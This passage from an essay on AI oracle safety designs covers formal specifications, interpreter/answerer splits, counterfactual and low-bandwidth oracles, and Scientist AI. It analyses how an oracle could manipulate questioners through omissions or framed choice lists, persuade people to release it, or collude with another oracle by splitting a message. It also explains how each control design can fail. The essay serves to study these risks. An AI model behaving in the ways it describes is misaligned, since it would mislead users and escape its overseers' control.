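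Mechanical tests catch some of these errors. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property and the formal version leaves out "smallest", several numbers would pass. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* tested for this and flagged 5.4% of statements because Lean accepted proofs for two different answers. Two judges both called 187 of the 225 flagged statements unfaithful and 17 faithful, and they reversed the 17 verdicts once they learned that two answers had passed. The test works only for problems with a single answer, and only when a prover finds proofs for two answers.

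Judging faithfulness by reading is less reliable. *Fyan* (2026) re-examined 300 labelled statements from an existing benchmark for this task and changed 56 of the labels, partly because it applied a stricter definition.

Still, checking a short statement is far easier than checking a long argument. OpenAI's August results fill 249 pages, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze. A reader who trusts the proof checker needs to compare only the ten formal statements with the original problems. A formal query therefore reduces how much people must judge by eye, which gives an AI that knows their blind spots far fewer chances to exploit them. The AI could still do so if it writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements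 matched the original problems.

Readers also have to check that the paper and the Lean file contain the same argument. In September, OpenAI said it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and supplied a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has confirmed one, and mathematicians had spent a month trying to understand the other.

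### Specifications for things outside mathematics

Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply formal queries to the physical world. They propose that powerful machines run only software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification, a formal list of requirements. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not make a molecule without a proof that it was safe. They divide the work into discovering the necessary knowledge, writing the specification, writing the software and proving that the software meets the specification. AI may do everything except write the specification, which people do with AI's help, and it must not write the proof checker. One attraction is that persuasion can't defeat the proof, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate, bribe or blackmail people.

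Businesses want something similar on a smaller scale. The Czech business press article *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* (e15) describes companies that hope to sell guarantees that chips and the software in aircraft and nuclear plants will behave as specified. This is a practical answer to the charge of uselessness, but it falls well short of what Yudkowsky's Bob had in mind, which was protecting the world from other dangerous AI.

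Writing the specification again requires knowledge of people. Tegmark and Omohundro think that some specifications are easy, such as the requirement that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But someone who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so an oracle that talked its own operator into handing over a password would satisfy the requirement.

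"Safe for humans" is harder to specify because it requires an account of how molecules affect the body and which harms people will accept. Chemotherapy, for example, is poisonous, but patients still choose it. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with well-defined requirements rather than ones as broad as not driving humanity extinct, though they suggest that the highest level of rules might eventually encode basic human values.

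A proof about a physical thing depends on somebody's description of it. An oracle can prove that a bridge of a given shape will carry 4,000 cars if its steel has a certain strength, but the bridge can still fall if the steel has rusted. Tegmark and Omohundro list this among the problems to solve, and ask for ways to limit the error in describing a physical system as a computation and for sensors that an attacker can't fool.

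Engineers have found specifications difficult to write even in a much simpler setting. The seL4 kernel, the core of a small operating system, is one of the best-known pieces of formally proven software. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that its builders needed extensive iteration before the formal specification matched the behavior they intended. Their task was simpler because the people who wanted the kernel were mostly the ones who wrote its specification, and the specification did not have to describe people.

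Suppose a city asks an oracle for a timetable with a proof that, at every station and at every minute of the service, the next train is at most 15 minutes away. The oracle might propose closing the three stations hardest to serve, and its proof would be valid because the requirement covers only open stations. If the planners add that every home must be within a kilometre of a station, the oracle might propose ending the service at nine in the evening. If they also fix the hours, it might propose trains too short to hold everyone waiting, and the proof would still be valid.

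The planners can fix each fault they notice, and each fix adds a fact about passengers to the specification. The finished document would record what passengers want but not how they react to what they read, and anyone could inspect it line by line. It is hard for the planners to know when it is complete. If they follow Tegmark and Omohundro's advice and ask an AI what they have left out, they are asking in ordinary language about what people want, and an AI that knew only timetables could not answer.

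## Designs that limit how a model of the questioner is used

An AI would have to know a good deal about passengers to tell the planners what they had left out. Some designers accept this and try to control which part of the system has that knowledge, or what the system can gain by using it against the person asking.

### An interpreter and a separate answerer

The most direct design has two components. An interpreter reads the question, works out what the person wants and writes a self-contained problem. An answerer solves that problem without seeing the original question. At the station, the interpreter might turn "Does the 9:15 go to Leeds?" into a request for the arrival time of every train to Leeds in the next hour, and the answerer would need only the timetable.

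Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2012 that such a split does not improve security. There is a good case for that conclusion, because the split only moves the system's knowledge of people from one part to another. The interpreter has to understand questioners just as well as an undivided oracle would, and it also decides what the answerer works on. If it passed on only the question of whether the 9:15 stops at Leeds, the answerer would return "Yes", which is true but unhelpful to the questioner and helps the railway fill its seats.

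An oracle can be split into an interpreter, which models the questioner, and an answerer, which does not. The interpreter can be much less capable than the answerer. A clerk can guess why somebody asks about a train, while designing an alloy may take superhuman ability. In an undivided oracle, a superhuman search for answers can draw on all the system's information about the questioner. Splitting the oracle leaves the superhuman component with no such information, and the interpreter is no better at planning than a person. Arbital proposes an exception for programmers that allows a model of their intentions too coarse for manipulation, and the same limit could apply to the interpreter.

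The questioner can also read the problem the interpreter has written before the answerer starts work. The problem is short, and the questioner is best placed to judge whether it matches what they meant. But people tend to approve a translation that resembles their own words. The traveller would probably accept "Check whether the 9:15 stops at Leeds", because that is what they asked. Even experts missed errors when reviewing formal theorem statements.

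A system that is weak at solving problems may also still be good at persuading people. Today's language models are the obvious candidates for the interpreter, and in 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found that such models persuaded people better than champion debaters did. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the interpreter write only short problems in a fixed form, since the AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited the length and speed of its responses.

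The questioner also has to understand the answer. An engineer can read a table of alloys, but a mayor may need someone to explain it. If the interpreter writes the explanation, it chooses what to leave out, and it knows enough about the mayor to mislead them deliberately through those omissions. Showing the answerer's full output alongside the explanation would let an expert compare the two.

Separating the interpreter from the answerer works well for questions about alloys, proteins and timetables, where the interpreter can state the problem without describing the person. It can't do this for a question about the job in Aberdeen, because the problem would have to include the salary, the sick parent and the bad manager, and the answerer would then know the questioner.

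### Asking the questioner

An oracle can hand some of the interpreting to the questioner by asking what they meant. The benefit depends on how much the answer would improve:

Σ P(g|q) × max V(g, a) − max Σ P(g|q) × V(g, a)

P(g|q) is again the probability of goal g given the question, and V(g, a) is now the value of answer a to someone with that goal. The first term is the expected value when the oracle learns the goal before choosing an answer, and the second is the expected value of the single answer that does best on average. At the station the difference is 1.0 − 0.98 = 0.02, which is probably too small to justify taking up the traveller's time. When a question fits ten goals equally well and the answer can address only one, the difference is 0.9.

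This calculation requires a probability for each goal, so the oracle still needs to know what people generally want. A clarifying question replaces only knowledge of the individual questioner.

When a questioner answers a clarifying question, the system gets information it could also use to manipulate them, and questioners have good reason to answer truthfully. In the persuasion game MindGames, OpenAI's o3 did much better against a simple program once the researchers supplied the same kind of information, the target's beliefs and preferences. Clarification also turns one answer into a conversation, and in the 2025 political experiments, conversations persuaded people more than written messages did.

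In the same game, o3 rarely asked human targets about their knowledge or preferences. The researchers had told it to persuade, and an assistant told to help might ask more often. Still, the result suggests that designers can't assume a model will ask when it should, and have to make asking part of the design.

A more limited version offers the questioner a list of readings to choose from. Choosing one of eight reveals at most three bits of information, while a free reply can reveal any amount. The questioner can also see which readings the system considered. Suppose a mayor asks whether a bridge is safe, and the oracle offers three readings: under today's traffic, in a strong wind, or with a full load of lorries. A mayor who picks the first may never think to ask about a risk missing from the list, such as what happens if nobody repairs the bridge for ten years.

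The oracle could therefore use the list to manipulate the questioner. If there are 20 plausible readings and the oracle shows three, it can choose among 1,140 different lists. That gives it about ten bits of influence, as much as choosing one theorem from a thousand. Adding a "something else" option helps only a mayor who already knows what is missing. A list written by people in advance would be safer, but it would suit only questions they had foreseen.

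The questioner also has to understand the choices. A mayor may not know whether they mean the bridge's ultimate strength or its resistance to fatigue. The oracle would have to describe each reading by its consequences, which requires predicting, to some extent, what the mayor will understand.

### One answer for everybody

An oracle could instead write every answer for a typical reader. Its designers would give it a general model of what people want and understand, but prevent it from tailoring answers to the person asking. The answer to a routine question at a train station would suffer little from this, but a letter to an estranged sister would suffer much more.

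Some readers also differ from the typical reader in ways that change the correct answer. Two medicines may be safe together for most adults but dangerous for someone with kidney disease. The oracle can list the exceptions, but this makes the answer longer and relies on patients to recognise whether any apply to them.

The 2025 political experiments suggest that withholding personal information would barely make an oracle less persuasive. The stronger reason to give everyone the same answer is that it prevents the system from singling people out, the way Williams and colleagues' chatbot singled out its most gullible simulated users.

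An invented example shows why uniform answers are easier to police. Suppose 10,000 travellers get the bare "Yes" about the 9:15, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of finding out about the 9:30 and complaining. The chance that nobody complains is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. If the system instead gives the bare "Yes" only to the 200 travellers least likely to find out, each with a one in 10,000 chance of complaining, the chance that nobody complains is about 98%.

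Uniform answers are hard to enforce because two people seldom word a question the same way, and the wording contains clues about the person. Designers would have to reduce each question to a standard wording before the oracle read it, which would again require the interpreter. A uniform answer can also mislead everyone. The railway could give all 10,000 travellers the bare "Yes" and accept a few complaints.

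### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to remove an oracle's incentive to use its knowledge against readers, without limiting that knowledge. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle could be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then always give such an answer. Switching it off before anybody read the answer would remove that incentive, but also any incentive to answer well.

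Their counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by earning a score only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer:

1. People ask for a quantity F that somebody will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit in three months.
2. The oracle gives a number, o, before anybody knows whether people will see it.
3. With some small probability, a program hides the answer from everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
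4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the program switches it off. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until it can measure F and then rewards the oracle for how close it came.

The reward can be −(F − o)², a proper scoring rule, meaning one that a forecaster maximises on average by giving its true expectation. The average reward is minus the variance of F, minus the square of the gap between o and the expected value of F. The oracle can't change the variance, so it does best by setting o to the expected value of F.

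Suppose people ask how many passengers will try to board the 9:15, and 300 will if nobody sees a forecast. A forecast of 50 would draw a crowd, which might suit some aim of the system. With an erasure in 1% of cases, the scores are:

| Forecast | Score if nobody reads it (1%) | Score if people read it (99%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | −62,500 | 0 | −625 |

The false forecast might draw the crowd, but the oracle would gain nothing, because the program has already switched the oracle off with a reward of zero. If the forecast is erased and nobody reads it, the oracle loses heavily. Making erasures rarer reduces the expected loss from a false forecast but never turns it into a gain.

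Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company made 70% of what it would have made if nobody had read it, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have made 6 with nobody reading the forecast, and the oracle predicted 6, publishing that forecast raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's errors fell to zero on the forecasts that nobody read, but not on the others. By their formula, every published forecast should end up too low by 30% of what the company would have made if nobody had read it.

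An oracle scored on the forecasts that people read would learn to forecast 10.5 for this company, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would come true, but only because publishing it raised the company's profit. The counterfactual oracle gives up some accuracy so that it does not aim for such influence. It also doesn't have to choose between forecasts for the bank that fails if people hear that it will, because it reports what would happen if nobody heard the forecast.

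An oracle built this way can use knowledge of people that a physics-only system would lack. It could forecast employment after a new payroll tax, provided the tax went ahead in the cases where nobody read the forecast. People can ask it whether a medical treatment will work, but only if they will test the treatment after an erasure. They also can't replace an erased answer by asking a second oracle, because the first could predict this and forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

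The scoring rule must already capture the intended question. If the mayor asks whether the bridge is safe, the rule's writer must decide whether to score the oracle's estimate of the chance of a collapse within ten years or its prediction of the repairs that inspectors will order. The oracle will answer whichever question the rule scores. The writer, rather than the oracle, interprets the mayor's question, and can make the same mistakes as people who translate theorems into formal statements. Explanations are even harder to score, because how well an explanation informs a reader can't be scored unless someone reads it.

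The protection also requires that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring and that its training produces a system that pursues only this reward. Krueger and colleagues found that training for immediate scores sometimes fails to produce such a system. A company could also undo the design without changing the reward, by comparing several versions and keeping the one whose published forecasts brought in the most customers. This would again favour versions that influence their readers.

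### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that its designers believe contains nothing dangerous. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no".

The list and the reward together specify the question, without anyone putting it into words. Suppose the list contains 21 companies and the reward is (21 − r)/20, where r is the chosen company's rank by share price performance over the following week. The best performer scores 1, the second best 0.95 and the worst 0. The question is then which company's shares will do best that week.

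Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a clever enough oracle could infer people's goals without a stated reward, so people could ask for things like "We'll know it when we see it". They acknowledge that this takes a lot of knowledge. In one example, people ask which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. They fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgement can be entirely subjective, but the oracle must be "knowledgeable about us and our future reactions".

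An oracle like this has a full response model and an incentive to use it. If the judges assess the projects after two years, it will do best by choosing the project that will impress them most then, which may not be the most valuable one. The list prevents it from inventing a project to impress them, but some of the real projects on the list may be better at winning approval than at producing results.

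An answer can also bring about the event it predicts, because people read it. If a respected oracle names a share, for example, investors may buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies. They also require the oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

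Using several oracles raises the same problem. If designers trust messages of up to five bits, each oracle can choose among 32 messages, but two oracles together can produce 1,024 combinations. The designers have checked only the 32 individual messages. If each oracle supplies half of an answer and nobody can verify the first half before the second arrives, the two halves could form a message that gets both oracles released.

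A short list of allowed answers may well prevent an oracle from persuading someone to release it, but it does much less against small manipulations, because even the shortest list includes the "Yes" that fills the 9:15.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Given a question and a possible answer, the system estimates the probability that the answer is true. One component generates theories that would explain the available data, and another averages the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. Yoshua Bengio later founded the nonprofit LawZero to pursue the idea.

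Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Scientist AI's only action is to report a probability. Ideally, each question has just one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effect.

#### Separating claims from facts

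Language models learn to continue text as people would, including people who lie or want something. Scientist AI's training data would instead distinguish facts from records of who said what. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a claim that global average temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The data would record who made the claim and where, and the system would separately estimate whether it was true. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the output of computer programs would be recorded as facts.

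This addresses the human simulator from the diamond example, which reports what a person would believe. The system would answer questions about what people believe separately from questions about what is true. However, most training text outside mathematics and formal science consists of claims. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a system might not learn to handle factual questions in subjects where it had rarely seen any. They respond that whenever the system explains why somebody made a claim, it must include the truth of the claim among the possible causes, so it practises on factual questions throughout training.

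#### Ambiguous wording

Given an ambiguous question, Scientist AI would consider every plausible reading and weight each by its probability. Suppose the mayor asks whether the bridge is safe, and there is an 80% chance that this means safe under today's traffic and a 20% chance that it means safe for fifty years without repairs. If the probability that the bridge is safe is 0.99 in the first sense and 0.3 in the second, the combined answer is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.852. That figure is a reasonable summary of the uncertainty, but it isn't the answer to either question.

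Averaging is more useful for deciding whether to block an action or answer. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to check the actions and answers of other AI systems, including other copies of itself. If an action would be harmful under one plausible reading of a safety rule and harmless under the rest, the system can reject it without settling what the rule's author meant. But the mayor needs to see the readings separately. Bengio and colleagues say the system could show the statements its estimate relied on. These might reveal the two readings, and the mayor could then ask about each one.

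The 2026 paper uses "semantic coverage" for the requirement that the system never confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data prove it wrong. The paper assumes that enough data and computation will produce this. It argues informally that a wrong interpretation of a statement would fit badly with the statement's paraphrases, translations and logical consequences, and it suggests using such comparisons to test any system that is built. The argument is plausible for common words but less convincing for something like Erdős problem 124, where both versions made sense.

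#### Knowledge of people

Unlike the behaviourist genie, Scientist AI is designed with no limit on what it may know about people. It would estimate the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of individuals, predict deception and planning, and forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that predicting what an agent will do is different from being an agent.

In this design, the system uses the response model to prevent harm. Before releasing an answer, it compares the odds of some specified harm if it releases the answer with the odds if it stays silent, which requires some knowledge of people. For example, a patient might commit suicide after reading a hopeless prognosis. If the chance of that is 1% without the report and 3% with it, the odds roughly triple, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.12. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the report.

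Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss answers that are harmless individually but harmful together. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the logarithm of the odds, every one passes easily, but if the effects accumulate, the total of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Designers would therefore need a limit on the whole series as well. They would also have to specify which harms count, and a traveller missing a faster train is unlikely to be among them.

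The 2025 proposal borrows Armstrong's idea for forecasts that influence events, in which people could ask what would happen if the system's output had no effect on the world. The 2026 paper adds the option of releasing a forecast that the system would still make after allowing for people's reactions. For the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the first approach gives 6 and the second gives 10.5. Where several forecasts would each come true, ordinary program code outside the predictor chooses among them by a rule that people can inspect. Somebody therefore still decides whether the bank fails, but they have to write that decision into the rule.

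#### The safety argument and its critics

The only thing in this design that prevents the system from manipulating people is that it has no reason to. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the 2026 paper as a formal safety case. Its main requirement is that training use a fixed set of data and never reward the system for what happens after people read its answers. This rules out choosing between versions by how their predictions turned out after release, the kind of selection that produced steering in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

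Bengio and colleagues then prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same overall error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a system that checks a mental health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of those mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

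That number assumes the mistakes are independent, which the theorem doesn't require and the paper doesn't claim. A single bad habit, such as underrating the harm done by flattery, could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share of dangerous predictors could then be closer to 1%. The paper concedes that nobody can calculate C or R directly. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is large, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. The argument also excludes harms that one mistake could cause, so it doesn't rule out a misleading "Yes" at the station.

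Even a system with no aims might not tell people everything it knows. Bengio and colleagues say that making the system state its reasons only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since some of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words. According to the summary of his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio thinks such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That may be good enough for an oracle with no aims, because nothing would make its omissions favour one outcome. If it did have an aim, silence could steer people as well as lies could, as in the example of the two reactor designs.

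Another objection is that any oracle becomes an agent once people carry out its plans. The usual reply is that an agent chooses its outputs to bring something about, so its outputs would change if people were going to respond differently. An honest oracle's answer stays the same whatever people do with it. This reply works for forecasts, but it is weaker when someone asks for a robot's control software and installs the result, because the software may pursue goals even if the oracle doesn't.

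Nobody has yet built the full system. The 2026 paper lists requirements for sorting claims from facts but gives no finished method, and it advises against starting the predictor from an existing language model. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current models' probabilities are already consistent without the special training. It cites earlier work in which language models broke simple rules of probability, for instance by rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone.

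Such inconsistency would also let someone choose between answers. Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance of rain, and a 50% chance of a train delay if it rains and 10% if it doesn't. These estimates imply a 26% chance of delay. If the model gives 40% when asked directly for the chance of delay, a railway could quote the lower figure to attract passengers or the higher one to discourage them.

The railway could misuse even a perfect predictor in other ways. Scientist AI rates the answers it is given, so another program has to choose which statements to submit and which results to display. That program could use the predictor to estimate how likely the traveller is to want to reach Leeds early, and then mention the 9:30. It could also use the predictor to find which reply would fill the 9:15, and the result would be just as accurate. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that people could use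 such a system to write propaganda tailored to its audience. They proposed using another copy of the system to refuse dangerous requests, but added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international agreements.
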